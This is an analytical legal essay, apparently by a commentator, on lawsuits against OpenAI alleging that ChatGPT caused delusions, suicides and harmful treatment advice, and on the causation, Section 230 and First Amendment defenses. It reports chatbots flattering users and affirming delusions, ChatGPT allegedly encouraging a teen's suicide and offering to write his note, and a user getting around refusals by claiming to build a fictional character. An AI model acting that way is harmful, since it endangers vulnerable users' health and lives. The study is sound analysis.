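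Three months later she became psychotic again. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". The new delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which had been prominent in the first episode, whereas lost sleep and prescription stimulants preceded both. This makes it harder for plaintiffs to argue that ChatGPT was the cause. She had also stopped her antipsychotic before the second episode, which may help explain it. Pierre and colleagues still conclude from the chat logs that ChatGPT helped her first delusions form, rather than merely featuring in them as a television might.

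They also warn that people who seemed healthy may have had unnoticed risk factors, such as a family history of psychosis or a mild mood disorder. That is a problem for the November 2025 suits, which, as Fortune (2025) reported, claim harm even to people with no earlier mental health issues. OpenAI's experts will look for such factors in each plaintiff's records.

In two other published cases, the chatbot seems to have reinforced or accompanied an illness that had another origin. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) reports on a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Its title attributes the episode itself to substance use. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already in treatment for psychosis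 when his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Cases like these are more useful to Lines than to Irwin, because Lines can win something by proving that ChatGPT made an existing illness worse. But a case report can't show how the patient would have done without the chatbot, and doctors tend to publish the striking cases.

Pierre and colleagues cite an earlier case that may be closer to Rosenthal's, in which a patient became psychotic after taking sodium bromide at a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors have long known that bromide can cause psychosis, so nobody had to show that conversation alone could cause it. If Rosenthal started, stopped or changed a drug on ChatGPT's advice, his experts could rely on what psychiatrists already know about that drug. If the advice didn't change his treatment, he would need the newer and more limited evidence about the effects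 of conversation.

In a much larger study, Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark screened the health records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found the terms in the notes of 126 patients and judged that 38 of these patients showed signs of possible harm. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, and six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness.

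These numbers can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask patients about chatbots. The researchers also couldn't know what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot. The study is useful to plaintiffs mainly because its evidence comes from notes that clinicians wrote during ordinary treatment, rather than from lawyers or journalists.

### How chatbots respond to delusions

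*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. Most of the messages came from chats with GPT-4o. A Google model labeled the messages using 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched the researchers' majority view 78% of the time.

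The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of replies. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The paper is less reliable on violence because it gives two different rates for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, 17% in one place and a third in another.

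This is good evidence that chatbots can respond badly to people in crisis, but weaker evidence that the responses made them ill. The researchers chose people who reported harm and had no logs from heavy users who stayed well, so they can't tell whether the flattery was unusual. They found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message, but this could be because romantic messages kept people talking or because people who were already attached wrote more. The study and the lawsuits may also involve some of the same people. Some participants had appeared in news stories, and the delusions in the logs included faster-than-light travel, which was also the subject of Irwin's delusion.

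Elaine Shen and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selected users by writing the messages themselves. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) summarizes their experiment, which appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and style, and two clinicians rated the replies. With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic statements as for the neutral ones. With GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, the odds were nine times as high.

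Odds can make a difference sound larger than it is. If one neutral statement in 21 got a poor reply, the odds would be 1 to 20. Odds 43 times as high would mean poor replies to about two in three psychotic statements, roughly 14 times the rate for neutral statements. That would still be a very large difference, and the comparison with neutral statements makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything but the psychotic content. However, no patients took part, so the experiment can't show that a poor reply makes anyone ill.

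It also tested single messages. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks and rarely arises at a single tipping point. *DelusionEval* (2026) calls for tests that use long, realistic conversations with vulnerable people.

Nobody could ethically run a trial that tried to make people psychotic. The closest experiment that Moore and colleagues cite is a randomized trial in which a generative AI chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. This gives the plaintiffs some support on general causation because it shows that talking to software can change a person's mental health, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT can cause delusions.

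Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) that a user's existing vulnerabilities interact with chatbot features such as sycophancy. They call this mechanism provisional, which seems right. There is reasonable evidence so far that chatbots can reinforce delusions in vulnerable people, but weaker evidence that they can start psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well.

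### From OpenAI's percentages to numbers of people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) is the source of the 0.07% estimate for psychosis and mania, or 560,000 people a week. It also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

Adding the two would count some people twice, because one user can show both kinds of signs. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* describes the 560,000 as turning to ChatGPT for mental health help, but OpenAI counted people by signs in their messages, regardless of why they used ChatGPT. OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives. When a condition is this rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

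Neither number measures how many people ChatGPT harmed. In a 2019 review, Jongsma and colleagues estimated that about 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 800 million users would have about 216,000 new cases a year, or more than 4,000 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. If one user in 100 were a heavy user, about 40 heavy users would develop a psychotic disorder in an average week by coincidence, and some of them would have long and alarming chat logs.

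The illness can also cause heavy use of ChatGPT. People in a manic episode often sleep little, talk a lot and become absorbed in grand projects, and ChatGPT is available all night. Irwin's 1,460 messages in two days could be a cause of his psychosis, a symptom of it, or both.

A study could separate these explanations by following heavy and light users who were similar at the start. If heavy users developed psychosis at more than twice the rate of light users, and nothing else explained the difference, most cases among heavy users would be due to their heavy use. An expert could then say that ChatGPT was more likely than not the cause in a typical case. In *Cooper v. Takeda* (2015), a suit over a diabetes drug and bladder cancer, a California appeals court accepted this kind of reasoning and held that the expert didn't have to rule out every conceivable alternative. The Danish study had no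 comparison group, so it can't be used to compare these rates.

OpenAI may have better data. It could apply its detection system to old conversations and check whether signs of psychosis rose after it launched GPT-4o in May 2024 or fell after it introduced GPT-5. Plaintiffs could ask for that analysis in discovery. Other things changed in those months, including the number and kind of users, but a sharp rise or fall when the model changed would be stronger evidence than any single chat log.

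### OpenAI's answer to the Raines

On November 25, 2025, OpenAI answered the suit over Adam Raine's suicide. Its central claim was that a full reading of his chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company relied first on his history of suicidal thoughts.

That history doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because the rule on susceptible people protects someone who had suicidal thoughts before. The Raines also say ChatGPT's replies got worse in January 2025, about three months before their son died. They still need to explain why he acted in April and not earlier, and OpenAI can point to anything else that changed in his life during those months.

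OpenAI also relies on ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replies in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* that in the last hours of Adam's life ChatGPT gave him "a pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note. If the logs support this, a jury might decide that the last messages mattered more than the earlier referrals. The referrals could also hurt OpenAI, since they suggest that its software repeatedly detected the danger.

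In its answer, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including his attempts to get around its safeguards. In a California product case, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Edelson says Adam used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." The family alleges that OpenAI, in its rulebook for the model, instructed it to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. If so, it isn't surprising that a teenager could get past a refusal by saying he was building a character. OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards also suggests that it expected some users to try.

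Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce an award. California juries divide responsibility by percentage, even in strict liability cases, and OpenAI blames both Adam's failure to heed warnings and the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress." If "others" includes his parents, this defense could reduce the damages they recover for themselves. Blaming them in front of a jury is also risky, particularly if ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his plan from his parents.

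The terms of use are OpenAI's weakest defense against the Raines. They required a parent's consent for users under 18, banned use for suicide or self-harm, and stated that use was "at your sole risk". But California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and in *Vandermark v. Ford* (1964) the state's Supreme Court held that a seller's contract terms couldn't limit its strict liability to an injured buyer. The ban is also unlikely to stop a person in crisis, as suggested by OpenAI's estimate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats.

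Adults such as Lines and Rosenthal can't cancel a contract by arguing that they were minors, so OpenAI's terms could matter more to their negligence claims than to a minor's. California courts enforce some clear waivers of ordinary negligence, but not of gross negligence. In OpenAI's terms, the "sole risk" sentence also says that users won't rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts, so it seems more like a warning about mistakes than an agreement not to sue over a psychiatric injury.

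EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that OpenAI responded to Scott Winters's suit by citing its terms, under which people should not use ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI will probably make the same argument against Rosenthal. Rosenthal can answer that asking about treatment is one of the most foreseeable uses of a chatbot, especially if he asked after ChatGPT Health launched.

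In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day it answered the Raines' complaint, OpenAI promises to handle these cases "with care, transparency, and respect". It says the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats and that its own answer included "difficult facts" about his mental health and life. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In an update on December 17, it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, so the public may eventually be able to check both accounts. In 2026, after the court coordinated the California cases, OpenAI restated these principles and said they would apply to new suits. Plaintiffs can therefore expect close examination of their medical histories.

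### Suicide as an intervening act

The families face a further objection that Rosenthal doesn't. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the death. The leading California case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a widow blamed her husband's suicide on threats and accusations. Under the appeals court's ruling, a careless defendant is liable if the conduct caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to die, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even without such an impulse, if the conduct was a substantial factor in the suicide.

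This rule creates a difficulty for the family of Mathias Habib, who say he was healthy until ChatGPT persuaded him that death was freedom. That account leaves OpenAI with fewer other causes to suggest, but it also makes his death look more like a considered decision. His family would need an expert to explain how the conversations overcame a healthy 15-year-old's ability to resist. Joe Ceccanti's case may fit the rule better, because his family's lawyers attribute his death to a delusional disorder.

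The families can also argue that the risk of suicide is what made OpenAI's conduct careless. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), a patient admitted after a suicide attempt jumped from a hospital window. The California Supreme Court sent his family's case back for a new trial because guarding against such an act was part of the hospital's job. The comparison works only if a judge first finds that OpenAI, too, had a duty to protect its users. It is strongest where ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the suicide, because OpenAI then can't easily call the death an independent event.

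### California's bar on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) says the bill responds to a concern that courts may struggle to apply rules based on foreseeability and blame when machine-learning systems behave in ways their developers didn't foresee. The law firm Baker Botts says the law took effect on January 1, 2026, and calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

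The bill bars OpenAI from arguing that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. OpenAI can therefore still argue that nobody could have predicted a particular reply, which is close to arguing that ChatGPT acted on its own. The California Legislature's analysis also cites an older rule that people are not responsible for injuries to the extent that the victims brought them on themselves.

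Assembly Bill 316 may change little in *Raine*, where OpenAI blames Adam's history, his conduct and other people rather than claiming that ChatGPT acted on its own. The bill could matter more to the licensing claims, where OpenAI would naturally argue that no employee chose the diagnosis or meant to make one. Plaintiffs could respond that this only rewords the argument the bill forbids. OpenAI would reply that it is only denying intent, which plaintiffs have to prove.

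Most of the disputed chats took place before the law existed. The presumption against applying new laws to past conduct doesn't usually cover procedural rules, so the plaintiffs can argue that a ban on a defense is procedural, and OpenAI can argue that it isn't.

### Evidence in a hospitalization and in a death

A survivor such as Rosenthal can testify, and he also has hospital records. Staff will usually have noted his symptoms and any drug use before anyone thought of suing. OpenAI can ask the court to order a psychiatric examination, and by suing over his mental health he gives up much of the confidentiality of his psychiatric records. His memory may be unreliable, though, because people often remember only part of a psychotic episode or reinterpret it afterwards.

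In his complaint, quoted by Good Morning America, Irwin alleges that he suffered from "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an official psychiatric diagnosis. His lawyers would do better to rely on his psychiatrist's diagnosis of brief psychotic disorder, which is official. Recovery is also hard to interpret, because a patient who improves in hospital has usually stopped using the chatbot, started medication and begun sleeping again at about the same time.

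When a user has died, nobody can dispute the injury, and the chat log may show what he read in his last hours. But he can't say whether a reply persuaded him or only agreed with a decision he had already made. The relatives who can describe his last months may also be plaintiffs. In their *First Amended Complaint*, Adam Raine's parents sue for themselves and on his behalf, so they are witnesses with a large stake in the result.

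Rosenthal may have the better evidence, but his medical history makes causation harder to prove because his mental health struggles began before at least some of the advice. He needs to show, with dates, what ChatGPT told him to do, how he then changed his treatment, and when he got worse. If the decline began after he followed the advice, and the change in treatment could medically have caused it, he has a good argument on causation. If he was already heading toward hospitalization when he asked for advice, OpenAI could win on causation however bad the advice was.

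## Section 230 and the First Amendment as defenses

A plaintiff who can prove causation may still lose to one of two federal defenses. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. The First Amendment limits courts' power to award damages for speech. The defenses conflict because Section 230 applies only if ChatGPT's replies are someone else's content, while the First Amendment defense is simplest if they are OpenAI's own. Defendants may plead inconsistent defenses, so OpenAI doesn't have to choose at the start.

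### The three elements of Section 230

Suppose a diner posts a false review accusing a restaurant of poisoning people. The restaurant can sue the diner, but Section 230 stops it from suing the review site. To get this protection, a defendant generally has to show three things:

1. It provides or uses an "interactive computer service".
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
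3. "Another information content provider" supplied that information.

ChatGPT almost certainly meets the first requirement, since the statute's definition covers services that give many users access to a server.

Whether OpenAI meets the second depends on the claim. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let their negligent design claim proceed because Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted. According to the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024), a California judge later dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but let negligence claims continue, although Section 230 was one of the companies' main arguments. Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*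 credits the March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube to lawyers who framed social media harm as a product liability problem, although the jury found negligence.

Michael Lines's allegation that OpenAI rushed its safety testing resembles the claim in *Lemmon*. Rosenthal's complaint about treatment advice is different because he wants to hold OpenAI liable for the content of the replies, so he will probably have to defeat the defense on the third requirement.

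### Whether another person supplied ChatGPT's replies

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing information. OpenAI therefore loses the protection even if it only shares responsibility for a reply. It could point to the users who write the prompts and the people who wrote its training text as other sources.

The Ninth Circuit's *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) shows how courts divide responsibility between a website and its users. A roommate-matching site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that Section 230 did not protect these practices, because the site had contributed materially to the alleged discrimination. Section 230 did protect the site for an open comment box in which users wrote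 whatever they liked.

OpenAI's closest precedent may be *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), although that case involved only text copied from someone else's web page. A man complained that a Google search result ran his name together with words from an unrelated child indecency case. A federal appeals court ruled for Google, treating the automated excerpt as a kind of editing.

Some of ChatGPT's output is like that excerpt, as when a user asks it to reproduce a paragraph from a website and the website's author supplied the words. In the stalking suit, the ex-boyfriend presumably supplied the accusations and GPT-4o the clinical style, so OpenAI has at least a partial argument. Scott Winters's case is much harder for the company. He supplied his symptoms, but he didn't write the dosing schedule, and nobody who wrote an article about supplements decided what he should take at midday. The Raines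 can also argue that ChatGPT supplied content itself. They allege that it mentioned suicide 1,275 times, while OpenAI's monitoring system flagged a little over 200 mentions by Adam, according to Bloomberg Government.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't apply because "OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT output." Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested much the same during the Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, though remarks at oral argument aren't binding. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that year that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for generative AI. Plaintiffs will likely quote him, but his view of the statute doesn't bind the court.

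The California Supreme Court has read Section 230 broadly. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), which is unrelated to David Rosenthal, it held that the statute protected a woman who reposted another person's allegedly defamatory article. OpenAI would still need to show that someone else was the author of ChatGPT's replies. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's commentary on *Raine*, warns that extending the statute to algorithmic authorship would create "a blanket immunity for creators of expressive machines". Based on the statute's wording, I expect the defense to fail for most of the replies in these suits.

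OpenAI has raised Section 230 as a defense at least once, arguing in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit that the statute blocks their claims (Lawler, 2025, *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*). Listing a defense in an answer takes little effort, and leaving it out can forfeit it, so the filing doesn't show how much weight OpenAI puts on the argument.

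### Whose speech a chatbot's reply might be

The First Amendment restricts the government, but since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it has also limited what private plaintiffs can win, because a court order to pay damages is an act of the government. The harder problem for OpenAI is establishing whose speech ChatGPT's output is.

OpenAI could claim ChatGPT's replies as its own speech. It selects the training data, rewards some responses over others and writes the model's rules, somewhat as an editor makes choices about a publication. But an editor reads an article before printing it, and presumably nobody at OpenAI read the reply telling Allan Brooks that he wasn't manic before he received it. Claiming that reply as its own speech would also undercut OpenAI's Section 230 defense and make it harder to argue, against the licensing claims, that nobody at the company meant to diagnose anyone.

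OpenAI can avoid the problem by relying on the rights of the people who read ChatGPT's replies. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of communist propaganda mailed from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' right to receive the material, so it didn't matter whether the foreign senders had any rights. Users could likewise have a right to read what ChatGPT generates, whoever or whatever the speaker is.

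The argument is awkward in these cases because the listener is often the person who says the speech injured him. Rosenthal isn't asking a court to protect his access to ChatGPT's advice, so OpenAI would have to rely on the interests of its other users, who might lose useful health information if damages made the company more cautious.

### Songs, broadcasts and *McCollum v. CBS*

Courts have usually protected publishers when someone was harmed after reading, watching or listening to their work. In *McCollum v. CBS*, a suit over Ozzy Osbourne's music, particularly the song "Suicide Solution", a California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred the parents' claims unless Osbourne had meant to cause an imminent suicide and the music was likely to produce one. Lyrics recorded years earlier for a general audience clearly did not meet that test. The court added that Osbourne and his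 record company could not reasonably have foreseen the death, and that liability would push artists to censor themselves.

Both concerns are weaker for ChatGPT, because users have often described their state of mind before it replies. OpenAI can also change its reply to one suicidal user without depriving anyone else of anything, as withdrawing a song or book would.

A California Supreme Court decision, *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), also supports the plaintiffs. A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station and briefly rejected its First Amendment argument, since the station had caused physical injury by urging people to act. The *McCollum* court distinguished *Weirum* because the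 station's broadcasts had urged listeners, in real time, to do something dangerous.

The Raines' account of Adam's last hours, with its alleged "pep talk", resembles the radio contest more than the records. Mathias Habib's family has a harder case, because plenty of books make arguments like those in his alleged philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. Messages about his own plans would help the family more than messages about the meaning of life. Both families would still face the question of intent if a judge applied the *McCollum* test.

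### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known ruling on chatbots and free speech comes from a suit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using the app in April 2023 and allegedly fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In February 2024 he asked the character what would happen if he came home right away. It allegedly replied, "please do my sweet king", and he shot himself moments later. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court in Orlando.

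Character Technologies asked Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred every claim. She ruled on May 21, 2025 (*Order*, 2025), before the parties had exchanged evidence on the merits.

Conway first held that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of the young men it couldn't serve. The company then had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and it relied on comparisons with video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection. Conway asked how the output resembled them and found that the company had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in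 which Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform has an AI tool remove "hateful" posts.

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She left the question open, and the company could have raised it again with evidence. Bloomberg Government overstated the ruling when it wrote that she rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects chatbot output.

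Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas in it. Garcia objected to sexual and suicidal content, but also to the lack of age checks and reporting tools and to characters that imitated human habits such as stuttering. Conway reasoned that the alleged design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

Conway also let most of the other claims proceed, including negligence, failure to warn and the claims against Google, but she dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Her decision on deceptive practices is relevant to the unlicensed-therapy arguments against OpenAI. Some characters had labels such as "Psychologist", but she noted that Garcia never alleged Sewell believed they were licensed. She let the deceptive-practices claim proceed because he allegedly believed the characters were real.

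*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, explains that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. FIRE urged an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The companies agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision and no jury heard the case.

The ruling doesn't bind a California judge, because it comes from a federal trial court and applies Florida law to the product question. The First Amendment is the same in both states, so the federal judge's reasoning on speech could persuade a judge in San Francisco. But she gave a reason to wait for evidence, which is less useful to plaintiffs than a holding that chatbot output isn't speech.

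### The argument over Conway's reasoning

Garcia's lawyers argued that the First Amendment protects speech and not predictive text, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). TLPC, a University of Colorado law clinic, supported them in a brief. It argued that a model's output lacks human intent, and that free speech law should exclude it, just as copyright law excludes work without a human author.

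Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, considers this plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that a court could sensibly ask only who the speaker is. He thinks the defendants caused some of the confusion by relying on listeners' rights, which let them avoid claiming the output as their own. He adds that Barrett's opinion isn't binding law.

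I find Goldman more persuasive on this point. If text without a human author had no protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize its governor, and no user could object. The copyright comparison doesn't settle much either, because copyright rewards authors, while free speech law also protects readers. A court can accept that ChatGPT's replies are speech and still let a plaintiff sue over them, since people regularly pay damages for speech such as fraud, defamation and bad professional advice.

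### Suing over design

The plaintiffs usually reply to both defenses that they object to ChatGPT's design, not its ideas. The Raines' complaint calls Adam's death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." This approach predates the ChatGPT lawsuits. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* identifies as Garcia's lawyers, also filed the seven suits of November 2025.

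Goldman calls the distinction between design and content "completely nonsensical". He argues that design choices are themselves expression, that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that courts may lack the power to order some of the fixes. For example, he said the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which weakened that part of his argument.

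His second objection is harder to answer. The automatic cutoff Lines wants would suppress no opinion, even though the software would have to process the user's message. But much of Lines's account concerns ChatGPT's agreement with his delusions, and an order to stop that agreement would restrict which statements ChatGPT's responses may endorse.

### Medical advice and professional speech

The design argument fits Rosenthal's case poorly because he complains about the advice itself. His better answer is that states have long regulated the advice professionals give to individual clients. A patient can sue a doctor for recommending the wrong drug, even though the doctor only talked.

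In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required pregnancy centers to post notices, some of them about state-funded abortion. The majority held that speech doesn't lose protection merely because a professional is speaking. But it said states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, and gave malpractice law as an example.

The distinction between general information and personal advice appears in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about a man who published investment newsletters after losing his registration as an adviser. The Court ruled for him based on the wording of a statute. Justice Byron White, writing separately for three justices, would have decided the case under the First Amendment. In White's view, a person practices a profession when they take charge of a client's affairs and exercise judgment about that client's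 circumstances, but not when they write for the public at large. That view would help Rosenthal, because ChatGPT allegedly advised him about his own treatment. But White's opinion wasn't the majority's, and *NIFLA* rejected the broad theory that lower courts had built on it.

Two later decisions help OpenAI. In *Hines v. Pardue* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with a retired Texas veterinarian who emailed advice to pet owners without examining their animals. The court treated his advice as speech even though each email concerned a particular animal. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled for a Colorado counselor who challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court treated her talk therapy as speech and held that the lower courts should have reviewed the ban more strictly because it favored one viewpoint.

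Neither decision gives unlicensed people a right to practice. Both the veterinarian and the counselor had licenses, and requiring doctors to qualify before they treat anyone doesn't favor a viewpoint. *Chiles* is probably a greater threat to the claim of Rita Chesterton, who alleges unlicensed psychotherapy, than to the claims of plaintiffs who received advice about drugs. The therapy she alleges consists entirely of conversation, while a plan for starting two antidepressants directs a physical treatment.

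OpenAI's best response is that malpractice law assumes a relationship between a professional and a patient, which ChatGPT and Rosenthal did not have. If a court finds that OpenAI diagnosed or treated Rosenthal within the meaning of section 2052, the case for regulating its conduct is strong. If ChatGPT only gave him information, OpenAI can compare itself to the publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia, and the First Amendment becomes a serious obstacle. A court could reach different conclusions about different messages.

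The strength of OpenAI's defense also depends on the remedy. Damages for one bad treatment plan resemble an ordinary malpractice award. Winters and Sam Nelson's parents want an order halting ChatGPT Health, which would cut off lawful information along with personal advice. OpenAI could therefore make a much better argument about the rights of its other users against that order than against damages.

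### OpenAI's arguments in the Florida State University case

OpenAI made its most recent arguments in the federal suits over the Florida State University shooting. In September 2026, it asked the court to dismiss Vandana Joshi's case, mainly on grounds of foreseeability and duty. Joshi replied in October that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Later that month, OpenAI sought dismissal of three more suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, Law360 reported. The Law360 summaries don't mention Section 230.

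The word "conduct" in Joshi's reply is important because her suit challenges more than ChatGPT's speech. She alleges that the accused gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. A true answer to that question is the kind of speech courts protect, and a student looking for a quiet lunch might ask the same thing. But Joshi also says OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Failing to raise an alarm isn't speech, so the First Amendment is a weaker defense against this claim, though OpenAI's argument that it had no duty to warn applies directly to it.

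The main precedent against OpenAI on factual information is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). A hired killer had followed a murder manual called *Hit Man*, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment didn't bar the victims' families from suing its publisher. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI has made no such concession, and Joshi would need evidence that ChatGPT kept helping after the gunman's purpose was clear.

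OpenAI will find the factual information argument harder to use against Rosenthal. Deciding what one man should do about his psychiatric treatment takes judgment, unlike finding the busiest hour at a student union, which anyone can look up. If ChatGPT made that judgment for him, he has no public source to compare it with.

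## Whom the plaintiffs sue, where, and for what remedy

A plaintiff who can overcome those defenses may still lose time or money by suing the wrong people or choosing the wrong court. Many of the private plaintiffs sue several OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in a California state court, and ask for court orders as well as money.

### OpenAI's companies

OpenAI is a group of companies, and plaintiffs usually name several of them. Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* gives a reason for naming each one: the OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent that set the safety mission, a for-profit company built and sold GPT-4o, and OpenAI Holdings owns the technology. Naming them all makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that Winters sued a company that had nothing to do with his injury.

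The lawyers may still have mixed up two companies. They treat OpenAI Group PBC as a new name for OpenAI OpCo, but Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), the complaint in the stalking suit, lists the two separately. If this is a mistake, Winters can fix it by amending his complaint.

Rosenthal is suing OpenAI, and CBS News's summary mentions no other defendant. He doesn't need another defendant to collect an award, since Texas values OpenAI at over $1.4 trillion. Suing others would help mainly by producing evidence and adding pressure to settle.

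### What makes an executive liable

In California, an executive's personal liability for an injury the company caused depends on the executive's own conduct, not on the position alone. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman put up outdoor lights after a burglary at her condominium, and the association's board ordered her to remove them. After she switched them off, an intruder raped and robbed her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the board members personally. To win such a case, a plaintiff must show that the director ordered or took part in the careless act, or failed to deal with a danger that the director controlled and should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that a sensible person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

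Winters's lawyers allege that Altman overruled OpenAI's safety staff and cut months of testing to launch GPT-4o in May 2024. If internal messages confirm this, Altman took part in the decision. Lines's lawyers allege that the testing lasted one week, but Matthew Bergman, who represents Sam Nelson's parents, put it at "about 10 days" in Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026). Either figure would support the claim that OpenAI rushed.

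Causation is a bigger problem. Winters received the most harmful replies in mid-2025, more than a year after the launch, and his own lawyers describe updates to GPT-4o in January, March and April of that year. Altman can argue that the model had changed too much for the 2024 testing to matter. Florida's attorney general is also suing Altman, and *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) alleges that Altman has personally chosen which features go into production. That allegation would cover the later updates, but the state will need evidence of particular decisions.

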